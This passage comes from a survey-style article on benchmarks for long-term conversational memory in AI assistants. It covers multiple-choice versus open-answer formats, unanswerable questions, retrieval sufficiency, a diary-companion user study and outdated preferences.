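| A-Mem | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemori | 72.5% | 66.4% |
| LightMem | 78.0% | 74.5% |
| Mem0 | 80.3% | 72.8% |
| E-mem | 86.3% | 65.2% |
| SoMem | 89.0% | 76.5% |

On LoCoMo, giving the model the whole conversation worked better than five of the seven memory systems. A LoCoMo conversation has only about 16,000 tokens, which a modern model can easily read in full, so LoCoMo is a weak test of whether a memory system is useful. On LongMemEval, whose histories are about seven times as long, four of the seven systems worked better than giving the model the whole history.

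With the whole history in context, GPT-6 Luna correctly answered 96% of the questions about something the assistant had said in a single conversation, but only 42% of those that required reasoning about dates.

The answering model also matters a lot. SoMem, which lets a model organize its memories in linked documents and keeps the original conversations, scored 90.2% on LongMemEval when DeepSeek V4 Flash replaced GPT-6 Luna. However, *Agent Zero Memory* tested eight models with its system, found that all scored between 92.2% and 95.6%, and concluded that the memory system determines quality. The findings may differ partly because GPT-6 Luna answered without reasoning in the main comparison. The two papers also report very different LoCoMo scores for Mem0, 92.5% and 80.3%, so a score is weak evidence about a memory system unless its answering model, software version and grader are known.

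### The same facts in two formats

An open question about a past conversation tests cued recall, and a multiple-choice question tests recognition. LongMemEval and LoCoMo mostly use open questions, but researchers sometimes convert them to multiple choice. *ElasticMem* (2026), for example, gives models ten options for each question on both tests.

In *LifeBench*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to compare the formats. They simulated a year in the lives of ten people, with about 14 events a day. A system has to work out what happened from the data on each person's phone, such as messages, photos, calendar entries and exercise records. Each person's data totals 3.66 million tokens, including irrelevant advertisements and chatter.

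The test has 1,486 short-answer questions and 517 multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice questions offer four answers and a fifth option, "not in memory". Some questions in the two formats cover the same content, so researchers can compare recall with recognition directly.

However, Cheng and colleagues report scores by question type, not by format, so their results don't show how large the difference is. The best of three memory systems, MemOS, answered 55.2% of all questions correctly. Hindsight scored 41.0%, although it had scored around 90% on LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

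Mixing the formats probably has little effect on these totals. A system that knows 45% of the answers and blindly guesses the rest when given five options would score 56% on the multiple-choice questions and 45% on the others, or about 48% overall.

*GroupChat-Bench* (2024), which has since added results for newer models, reports scores by format. Its conversations come from a simulation of the television series *Friends* with the characters renamed, presumably so that models can't rely on what they learned about the show in training. Each multiple-choice question has five options, and the table applies the usual correction for guessing to the multiple-choice scores.

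| Answering model | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Open answers | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 77.8% | 72.3% | 64.5% | 7.8 points |
| Gemma 4 | 77.6% | 72.0% | 59.0% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-OSS | 64.8% | 56.0% | 45.0% | 11.0 points |

The raw gaps were between 13 and 20 points, so lucky guesses account for less than half of the advantage of multiple choice. Some of the rest probably comes from partial memory, since a search may find enough to rule out some options. The options also give the model exact words to look for in the passages it has retrieved. Graders may also widen the gap by rejecting some correct open answers.

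People show a difference in the same direction, but perhaps for a different reason. A memory system's search often misses the relevant passage, so the answering model never sees it. Answer options can't bring that passage back unless the system also searches for the options.

The format can also change which questions look hard. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) found that open questions about long streams of recorded dialogue were considerably harder than multiple-choice ones. The two hardest types of question also swapped places when the options were removed. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which asked about the day's news, chatbots got 86.9% of the questions right with options and 70% to 71% without them, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. These chatbots could search for news, so the results are weaker evidence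 about memory for conversations.

The average gap between two question formats can hide large differences on individual questions. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.39 between GPT-4's results when it chose among options and when it wrote its own answers, where 1 would mean it got exactly the same questions right both ways. A right choice among options was therefore weak evidence that the model could have written the answer.

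### What the options and the question give away

Some questions can be answered without any memory of the conversation. If the question is "What does the user usually do to relax on Sunday mornings?" and the options are yoga, tax returns, a dentist's appointment and a board meeting, a model can choose yoga because it is the only relaxing option. The simplest check is to ask the questions without the conversation history and see whether the model still scores above chance.

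*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses only four-option multiple-choice questions about simulated conversations in which 20 users send text, photos and voice messages. To find questions that didn't require memory, the researchers had two models answer every question three times each without seeing the history. They removed a question if all six answers were right, unless the correct answer was a refusal.

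The filter removed 525 of 2,380 questions, or 22%. Guessing can't explain most of these. Even if each model gave the same answer all three times, two models guessing independently would both be right on one question in 16, or about 150 questions. After the filter, the two models scored 26% to 30% without the history, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Without this step, a benchmark may mistake common sense for memory.

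The remaining questions fall into four tasks:

- **Entity Recall** asks about a specific person, pet or possession, such as which of four pictures shows the user's magazine. Despite its name, it is a recognition test.
- **Long Pattern** asks about a habit that shows up across several conversations, such as cooking at home.
- **Personalized Recommendation** asks which suggestion suits the user. For someone who practices calligraphy and uses seals, the right choice is a seal-carving class.
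- **Answer Refusal** asks about something the history does not settle, and the right choice is the option that admits this.

For about half of the questions, the user states the evidence explicitly or makes it the subject of a photo. For the others, the evidence is only in the background. For example, a magazine lies on tables in photos of cats and living rooms, and the only sign that a user cooks at home is the sound of chopping and frying behind voice messages about other things.

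Answer options can also help a model reason backwards. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) notes that models can eliminate options or test each one to see which fits. It reports that models scored higher on multiple-choice science problems than when they had to calculate the answers, even after a correction for guessing. A model could use the same strategy on a multiple-choice question about how many days a delivery took.

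The order of the options matters if a model tends to prefer, say, the first one. Hu and colleagues placed the right answer at random among the four positions, so such a preference would have little effect on the average score. Random placement doesn't show whether a model got a particular question right by luck. A stricter method is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders, as Xia and colleagues did with definitions of words. Labels can also affect scores. Models in *GroupChat-Bench* scored 1 to 4 points higher when the options had labels than when the same choices appeared in an ordinary sentence.

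Some tests require the model to guess. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026) instructs the model to pick one of four options even if the dialogue doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Forced-choice tests like this one can't show whether a model recognizes when it has no memory of something.

*Connecting the Dots* (2026) makes guessing less useful by requiring the model to copy out the lines of dialogue that support its choice. In some of its questions, one or more of the four options may be right, so there are 15 possible answers and a blind guess has about a 7% chance of being correct, instead of 25%.

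### Questions with no answer

LongMemEval includes questions about things the user never mentioned. For example, a user who has mentioned a 10-gallon fish tank and a 20-gallon one may ask how many fish are in the 30-gallon tank. The right reply is that the user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank. The score on these questions is like the rate at which people in recognition tests correctly call foils "new".

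A score on unanswerable questions is easy to misread on its own, because a system that has lost everything will answer that it has no information and get every one right. For this reason, *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) left LoCoMo's unanswerable questions out of its main score. The paper studied memory systems that shorten old conversations, and deleting more of a conversation could have raised a score that included those questions.

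The CUE-Mem results show the problem clearly. The table gives scores for questions with explicit evidence, with the first three tasks averaged together.

| Method | Qwen3.6, other tasks | Qwen3.6, refusal | GPT-5.4-mini, other tasks | GPT-5.4-mini, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 30.0% | 74.9% | 29.3% | 51.6% |
| Whole history as text | 76.9% | 48.4% | 72.4% | 16.7% |
| A-Mem | 67.6% | 66.1% | 74.2% | 39.6% |
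| MemoryOS | 32.3% | 91.0% | 34.9% | 97.8% |

With no history, Qwen3.6 chose the refusal three-quarters of the time. MemoryOS had the best refusal scores in the table, but on the other tasks it did little better than a model with no history. GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, chose an unsupported answer to 83% of the unanswerable questions when given the whole history.

Hu and colleagues made these questions tempting by changing one detail of something true. If a user practices calligraphy, for instance, the question might ask what his sister practices, with calligraphy among the options. A model that remembers the hobby but not whose it is will choose calligraphy. Having the history therefore makes the mistake more likely, much as people are more likely to choose a familiar foil.

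Refusal scores were much higher when the evidence for the original fact was only in the background. Qwen3.6 averaged 97% on these questions across the memory systems, compared with 63% when the evidence was explicit. Hu and colleagues conclude that the systems had missed the background evidence and so had no reason to choose the tempting option.

Some results on the other tasks were far below chance. With MemoryOS, Qwen3.6 got only 2.7% of the Entity Recall questions with background evidence right, while blind guessing would give 25%. It must often have declined to choose, or systematically picked wrong options. The guessing correction would turn this score into minus 30%, so the correction makes no sense for a model that doesn't guess when it is unsure.

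Declining to answer unanswerable questions can raise a benchmark score considerably. *Route to Remember* included these questions when scoring LoCoMo, and its methods did badly on them until it added its check against a text store. The check raised the score on these questions to 73% and the overall score from about 46% to 60%. The same improvement would barely affect the total on LifeBench, where only 30 of 2,003 questions are unanswerable.

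### Failed searches and failed answers

A wrong answer may mean that the search missed the evidence or that the model misused the evidence it had. Evidence recall, the share of the marked passages that the search finds, helps distinguish these cases. If the search for the question about working hours returns only the statement about the average week, evidence recall is 50%, and the wrong answer is mostly due to the search.

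Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, describe a similar case from LongMemEval. A user asks how many days a remote shutter release for a camera took to arrive. The user had said in one conversation that they ordered it on February 5, and in another that it arrived on February 10. A search for the passages most similar to the question returned the order and other remarks about photography, but not the arrival, and the system's reply was about selling an old tripod. The results were all on topic, but they didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A second search method found both dates, and the same model answered "5 days".

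Researchers sometimes count a search as successful if it finds at least one marked passage. By that measure the first search succeeded. Li and colleagues also gave a language model the right answer and asked it whether the retrieved passages together were enough to support that answer. The table compares three systems on LongMemEval. The last is their own method, which breaks the question into the facts it needs and keeps searching for missing ones, up to a fixed limit.

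| System | Found a marked passage | Evidence judged sufficient | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 82.2% | 38% | 68.6% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 48% | 72.4% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 91.4% | 65% | 82.2% |

A-Mem found at least one marked passage much more often than Mem0 but answered fewer questions correctly. The three systems rank in the same order by sufficiency as by correct answers.

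But all three systems answered far more questions correctly than they had sufficient evidence for, with a difference of 31 points for A-Mem. Unanswerable questions, which make up 6% of the test, can explain only a little of this. The judge may have been too strict about what counted as sufficient, or the model may have guessed missing facts correctly. Either way, a correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked.

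Evidence recall also helps researchers improve a system one part at a time. When Wu and colleagues stored each exchange with a short list of facts extracted from it, the share of the evidence that appeared in the top ten results rose from 69% to 78% on the long version of LongMemEval. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 67% to 72%.

To measure the answering step separately, they gave models only the conversations that contained the evidence, as if the search had been perfect. GPT-4o answered between 82% and 92% of the questions correctly, depending on how they formatted the passages and whether the model took notes before answering. A much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, reached 76% at best.

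Hu and colleagues ran a similar test with CUE-Mem. When Qwen3.6 received accurate written descriptions of the evidence, it scored 85% on questions with explicit evidence and 81% on those with background evidence. When it received the whole history as text, it scored 77% and 38%. The background questions were therefore hard mainly because the evidence was hard to preserve or find in the history.

Some of the failed searches resemble failures of human recall. In LifeBench, one system had stored that a man did weight training before his first aerobic session, but it could not answer a question about his first "strength training" session. The question's wording did not match the stored words, much as the cue *lake* failed to remind people of *water* when they had studied it with *whisky*.

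Other facts are lost before any search begins. One LifeBench user discussed a report on monetary policy with his father, but the memory system saved only the word "report". Another user's neighbor recommended tobacco water and detergent water against aphids. MemOS found the right note, but its summary added chili-garlic water, which nobody had mentioned, and the answer included it. When Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT in August 2024, it tended to overwrite important facts as the conversation went on. Its accuracy was 58% on a set of short histories, compared with 92% for the same model reading the conversations directly.

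Evidence recall can't easily measure failures like these, because it requires a record of which original passages each result came from, and commercial chatbots often don't show what their searches return. A system may also answer correctly while its memory is wrong. For example, it might save a user's new address without deleting the old one and still happen to give the new one when asked.

*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a memory change separately. Its conversations contain instructions to remember, correct or forget something, and its questions ask which message changed the memory, what it changed and what should be stored afterwards. If a user asks an assistant to forget a temporary password but keep another fact, one question checks that the password is gone and another that the fact is still there. The systems did worst at reconstructing a series of changes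 in order, and even otherwise strong models had trouble with this.

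## Using earlier conversation without being questioned about it

A direct question such as "Where does my sister live?" makes it clear that an assistant needs a memory and which one it needs. Users' requests are often less explicit. For example, a user who has said that she doesn't like jazz may later ask what to do in New Orleans, where jazz is a major attraction. Her request doesn't mention jazz, so the assistant has to realize that her earlier remark matters.

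Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, use this example to introduce PrefEval, a test with 1,000 preferences, each paired with a later request. They designed the requests so that a generic reply would probably go against the preference. The user may state the preference plainly, reveal it by choosing among options that the assistant offers, or mention it in passing in a longer chat. Up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated real conversations separate the preference from the request.

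In one version of the test, the model writes a reply, and another model checks whether the reply respects the preference. In the other, the model picks one of four options, only one of which fits the preference. The models date from 2024. When about 3,000 tokens of unrelated conversation came between a plainly stated preference and the reply, most models respected the preference in fewer than 10% of their written replies. At the same distance, six models picked the right option 42% to 74% of the time. The usual correction for guessing lowers that range to 23% to 65%, which is still far above the rate for written replies.

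The options may not be the only reason for the difference. The multiple-choice question was about which option fitted the user's preference, so it also indicated that a preference was relevant. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar hint with written replies by adding a reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences, without saying what they were. The table shows how many replies to restaurant requests respected the preference. A turn is one user message and its reply.

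| Model | 10 turns in between | With reminder | 300 turns in between | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After 10 turns, Gemini could evidently find and follow the preference, but it rarely did so without the reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could not find the preference. GPT-o1-preview could find it at both distances. Reminders also led some models to invent preferences or decline to answer for lack of information.

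Scores on the two versions of the test correlated at 0.73 across models, prompts and distances. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest using the multiple-choice version in place of the written one, since it takes fewer resources to run. It is a reasonable way to rank models, but it would greatly overestimate how often a model follows a preference in the replies it writes.

### Four months with an AI diary

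PrefEval doesn't show whether users are happier when a system remembers more. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied this in *MemUse* with 40 people, 37 women and 3 men, who talked to an AI diary companion called Luke from November 2025 to February 2026. Luke ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers paid the participants to write about 2,000 English words a month on any topic. Together they completed 1,872 sessions and rated each from 1 to 7.

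Each session had one of seven memory conditions, chosen at random. Luke received a short summary of earlier conversations in all seven, and nothing else in one of them. Three conditions added the most important 10%, 50% or 100% of the user's earlier messages, along with Luke's side of the exchange. In the other three, a search picked ten messages from one of those same sets.

Sumida and colleagues also ran the seven conditions on three existing question tests, LoCoMo and two similar collections of conversations. Accuracy was 19.7% with the summary alone and 70.1% with the whole history. People's satisfaction barely changed. After the researchers excluded 11 people, mostly for giving nearly the same rating every time, 1,270 sessions remained. Adjusted for how each person used the scale, the average rating in every condition was within about 0.06 standard deviations of the average for the summary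 alone, and the whole history rated slightly lower.

Each session's type of memory was chosen at random, so this is good evidence that the extra memory did little for satisfaction. The study could reliably detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but would probably have missed one of a tenth. Every version of Luke had the summary, so the result doesn't show that memory is worthless. Users also rarely gave Luke much reason to remember anything. The researchers searched all the transcripts for clear references to earlier conversations, by either the user or Luke, and found 147, about one for every 73 user messages.

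### What Luke could answer and what it mentioned

In 72 of those cases, the user brought up the earlier conversation, either by referring back to it ("As I mentioned before") or by testing Luke ("Do you remember?"). Sumida and colleagues built a benchmark from these cases, with three to five questions for each about facts in the earlier conversation. They then compared the model's answers with its ordinary reply to the user.

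In one case, Luke had recommended Bruno Mars for upbeat music and four Japanese musicians, including Ryuichi Sakamoto, for relaxing. The user later wrote that they planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model had the whole history in its context, but it replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and named no music. With the same context, it answered Bruno Mars when asked directly about the upbeat artist, and it listed all four Japanese musicians when asked for them.

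Over all 72 cases, the model with the whole history answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, but its replies contained only 7.9% of the facts. On a looser measure, 22.2% of the replies, each judged as a whole, showed memory of the topic. Of the replies, 39% were generic, 26% conveyed only the gist of the earlier conversation, 24% included invented details, and only 8% fully incorporated the earlier details.

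### How much of the gap is a failure

A good reply would not mention every fact that the questions cover. In the ideal reply the researchers wrote for the music example, Luke is glad that the user will try the recommendations and names one piece by Sakamoto. The reply leaves out Bruno Mars and three of the four Japanese musicians, so it would not fully answer either of the questions above.

The benchmark has an average of 4.4 questions per case. The highest score to expect is about 23% if a good reply mentions one of the facts, and about 45% if it mentions two. The model's 7.9% is roughly a third of the lower figure, so the model fell short, but by much less than 71 points. Luke's instructions also asked for replies of one or two sentences, which left little room for detail.

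The 22.2% figure is a fairer measure of failure, because a reply can pass by showing memory of the topic in any way, and a good reply would nearly always do this. But the figure depends heavily on the grader. GPT-5.4-nano, which graded the replies, passed 25.4% of a set written by GPT-4.1-mini, while the larger GPT-5.4 passed 76.1% of the same set.

People found the grading difficult too. The first two raters passed 72.2% and 22.5% of the replies they read. Two new raters, who had first worked through examples with one of the researchers, passed 55.4% and 51.8% of a sample of 56 replies. GPT-5.4-nano passed 51.8% of that sample. The similar pass rates support the overall level of its scores, although it often disagreed with the raters about particular replies.

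### Stronger models, memory systems and prompts

Sumida and colleagues repeated the test with newer models from OpenAI and Google, and with two memory systems. Mem0 stores short facts that a model extracts from conversations, and Letta lets a model search its own archive of them. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the replies for both.

| System | Questions answered correctly | Facts mentioned in replies | Replies showing memory |
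|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, summary only | 44.9% | 7.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, whole history | 78.8% | 7.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history | 72.3% | 7.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole history | 82.9% | 13.6% | 52.1% |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 7.3% | 58.3% |
| Letta | 61.4% | 10.8% | 56.9% |

GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini at answering questions, but more than twice as many of its replies showed memory. Giving GPT-5.5 the whole history instead of only the summary raised its accuracy on questions from 50.0% to 82.9%, but the share of its replies that showed memory barely changed from 53.4%.

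Mem0 and Letta each more than doubled the share of GPT-4.1-mini's replies that showed memory, though the replies contained few of the tested facts. Letta also uses its own instructions, so the comparison with Mem0 better isolates the effect of memory. The paper doesn't test whether users would have been happier with either system.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. In a two-step version, the model first listed up to five specific details from the history that related to the user's message. It then wrote its reply with this list in its instructions, as notes from earlier conversations. The first step found the right details in 48 of 73 cases, but the reply left them out in 37 of those 48 (77%). Sumida and colleagues conclude that the failure occurs when the model writes the reply, after it has found the information. That is a fair reading, though the prompt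 still limited the reply to one or two sentences.

Another prompt instructed the model to mention one or two remembered details whenever the user referred to an earlier conversation. When the model had the whole history, this raised the share of replies graded as showing memory from 21.9% to 32.9%. When it had only the summary, the share rose more, from 24.7% to 41.1%, although summaries contained few of the tested details. The grader apparently gave some credit for phrases like "As you mentioned" whether or not a real memory followed.

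### When a reminder of the past is welcome

Satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher in sessions where Luke's reply showed memory of something the user had brought up. Satisfaction was not linked to accuracy on direct questions. But this result comes from 48 sessions with 16 users, and Luke succeeded in only 11 of those sessions. The difference was significant in some statistical tests but not in others, and reclassifying a single session moved one test past the usual threshold. Successful replies were also not randomly assigned to sessions, so users may have liked those sessions for other reasons.

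Luke also brought up earlier conversations on its own. The researchers' grading model classified 70 such cases as invited by the conversation (32), tangential (29) or badly timed (9). In the 8 badly timed cases with usable ratings, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's average. Eight sessions is a very small sample, but the result is plausible because bad timing meant that Luke had interrupted a goodbye or a topic the user had just opened.

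When Luke raised a topic, users continued it only 30% of the time. One user, asked how a child's day had gone, wrote instead about a serious fight with his wife. Well-timed mentions were not reliably linked to higher ratings. A system built to mention as many facts as possible could therefore score better on the benchmark while being less pleasant to talk to.

### Requests that need many memories

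Luke's replies needed only a detail or two from the past. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests systems on requests for plans, summaries and analyses that draw on several earlier conversations. Its 1,717 requests concern studying, personal finance, mental health, fitness and company reports. For example, a student might ask for a timetable of all the assignments she has discussed with an AI tutor. To make it, the system has to work out which of its memories to use.

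Qing and colleagues had a model write a reference answer from only the relevant conversations. The same model then answered using a memory system that had processed the whole history, and they scored this answer on a scale where the reference counts as 100. An ordinary search over the original conversations scored about 59, A-Mem 56.0, MemOS 47.5 and Mem0 17.3. Mem0 keeps short facts, which loses much of the detail that a plan needs. The choice of requests also put Mem0 at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept only requests whose answers got worse when they removed conversations.

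Finding the relevant conversations didn't guarantee a good answer. When the search found at least 80% of them, answers about finance averaged 7.9 out of 10, while answers about mental health averaged 6.4. Of the mental health answers, 53% had lost something that would clearly matter to the user.

In another experiment, the researchers gave models every relevant conversation in context and added irrelevant ones. Adding about two conversations that used similar words for a different purpose lowered scores by a quarter. Unrelated conversations did less harm. With ten of them added, scores were 8 to 19 points higher than with ten similar ones, depending on the model.

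The gap between the scores and 100 probably exaggerates the failures. Qing and colleagues acknowledge that an equally good plan could lose points for organizing the material differently from the reference. The comparison between similar and unrelated additions is more reliable, because both were scored against the same references.

### Memories that are out of date

A system can also use a memory that is no longer true. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that measures this. It simulates ten users who add, change and withdraw preferences, tasks and goals over a week, a month or three months. Systems have to remember facts, reason from them (for example, to work out what is left of a budget) and make recommendations.

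The score penalizes replies that use outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

where P is the share of the required current facts that the reply includes, A is the share of the listed outdated facts that it avoids, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all the facts listed. Suppose a reply should include three current facts and avoid two outdated ones. If it includes all three but also one of the outdated ones, P is 1, A is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, so the score is 0.8. A test that looked only for current facts would give it 1. The penalty is fairly mild, since a reply that included all five facts would still get 0.6.

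Recommendation is the task closest to ordinary conversation, because a user who asks for a film doesn't say which of her preferences matter. Systems that remembered facts well did not always recommend well. On the one-week histories, A-Mem scored 71.8 for remembering and 35.0 for recommending, while MemoBase, another memory system, scored 43.6 and 68.9. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for both, so the difference must come mainly from what the memory systems stored and retrieved.

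Uddin and colleagues examined 25 bad recommendations from the best-performing memory system and attributed 16 to outdated memories. In one example, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Another seven errors occurred because the system retrieved only some of the user's preferences. Incomplete retrieval was the main cause of wrong answers to the remembering questions, accounting for 18 of 25.

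Outdated memories hurt the memory systems more when histories were longer. The penalty took away an average of 18.2 points for a week of conversations and 29.5 for three months, out of a possible 300 across the three tasks. Models without a memory system lost fewer points on the longer histories, but only because the history no longer fitted in their context, which removed both current and outdated facts.

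### Changes that the user doesn't state

Users in Memora say when a preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the user mentions only an event that changes the preference. In the paper's example, a user likes to discuss philosophy through probing questions. She later mentions that she has become a chief executive, but not that she now prefers direct frameworks. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant should give her a framework.

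HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. For each question, the model chooses among five replies. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference, so researchers can see whether the model is relying on it. Later conversations often reflect the new preference as well.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main comparison, choosing correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Low scores are partly a result of the design, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without the history, which were 9.4% of the original set.

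All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, but the average difference was small (29.2% of errors, compared with an expected 25%). The models were also only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on average when a preference had changed than when it had stayed the same. Most of the difficulty in HorizonBench therefore comes from something other than the change in preference.

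In a smaller experiment with 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the conversations that expressed the old preference, described the event or reflected the new preference. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the whole history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 percentage points, so the models had failed to infer some of the changes from the evidence. GPT-6 Astra still got about half of the questions wrong.

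People can usually make the inference. Three annotators saw a user's old preference, the conversation about the event, and five possible preferences. The majority chose the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they did not have to find the old preference or judge which of five replies expressed the new one.

Inferring a change isn't always right, however. Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in several of those preferences. An assistant that assumed a user's tastes had changed after every new job or house move would often be wrong, and in real life it might do better to ask.

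Searching the history doesn't solve the problem. A search by shared words found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size found it for 22.1%. A conversation about a promotion has little in common with a question about being liked. Encoding specificity predicts a similar failure in people, because the question is a poor match for what they stored.

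### Recalling a fact and noticing that it matters

Using a memory without being questioned about it might be a harder form of recall, with the user's message as the cue. A request about New Orleans would be a much weaker cue for a dislike of jazz than a question about musical tastes. Alternatively, the assistant may need a separate skill, noticing that something from an earlier conversation is relevant.

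Psychologists study a similar problem called event-based prospective memory, which means remembering to do something when a particular event occurs. For example, someone who has a message for a friend has to remember it when they meet, without being asked for it. In a 1990 experiment, Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel gave people a short-term memory task and asked them to press a key whenever a certain word appeared in it. People who forget to act in such experiments can usually say afterwards what they were supposed to do, much as GPT-4.1-mini could list the musicians but didn't mention them.

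People are also more likely to notice the event if their current task draws attention to it. Someone sorting words into categories will notice the word *tortoise* more reliably than the syllable *tor*, because sorting depends on what whole words mean. Similarly, a model writing a sympathetic reply to a tired user could miss the mention of music because the task doesn't draw attention to it, although nobody has tested this in Luke's case.

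The comparison has an important limit, because in prospective memory people form an intention in advance, such as to give the friend a message. A user who says she dislikes jazz doesn't tell the assistant when to use this fact, so there is no intention for it to remember. A memory system could create one by storing the fact as an instruction, such as "avoid jazz when suggesting places to visit", but it would have to foresee the situations in which the fact will matter.

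With Mem0, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on questions was 37 points lower than with the whole history, but the share of its replies that showed memory was 36 points higher. This is hard to explain if using memory in conversation is only a harder form of recall, because a system that does worse on the questions should then also do worse in conversation. However, the reversal depends on a grader that sometimes gave credit to replies that only appeared to remember, and the replies with Mem0 contained no more of the tested facts.

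PrefEval's reminders are more direct evidence of a separate skill. They gave the model no information about the preference, yet raised Gemini's score from 7% to 91% after ten turns. Similarly, when Luke's users asked "Do you remember?", about half of the replies showed memory, compared with about a fifth for messages like "As I mentioned", which also name the topic but don't ask for a memory. However, there were only ten "Do you remember?" questions.

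Failing to notice relevant details can't explain all the errors. In the two-step test, the model picked out the relevant details but left most of them out of its reply. In HorizonBench, the question was about the preference that had changed, and GPT-6 Astra had only the relevant conversations to read, but it often failed to work out what the user's new situation implied.
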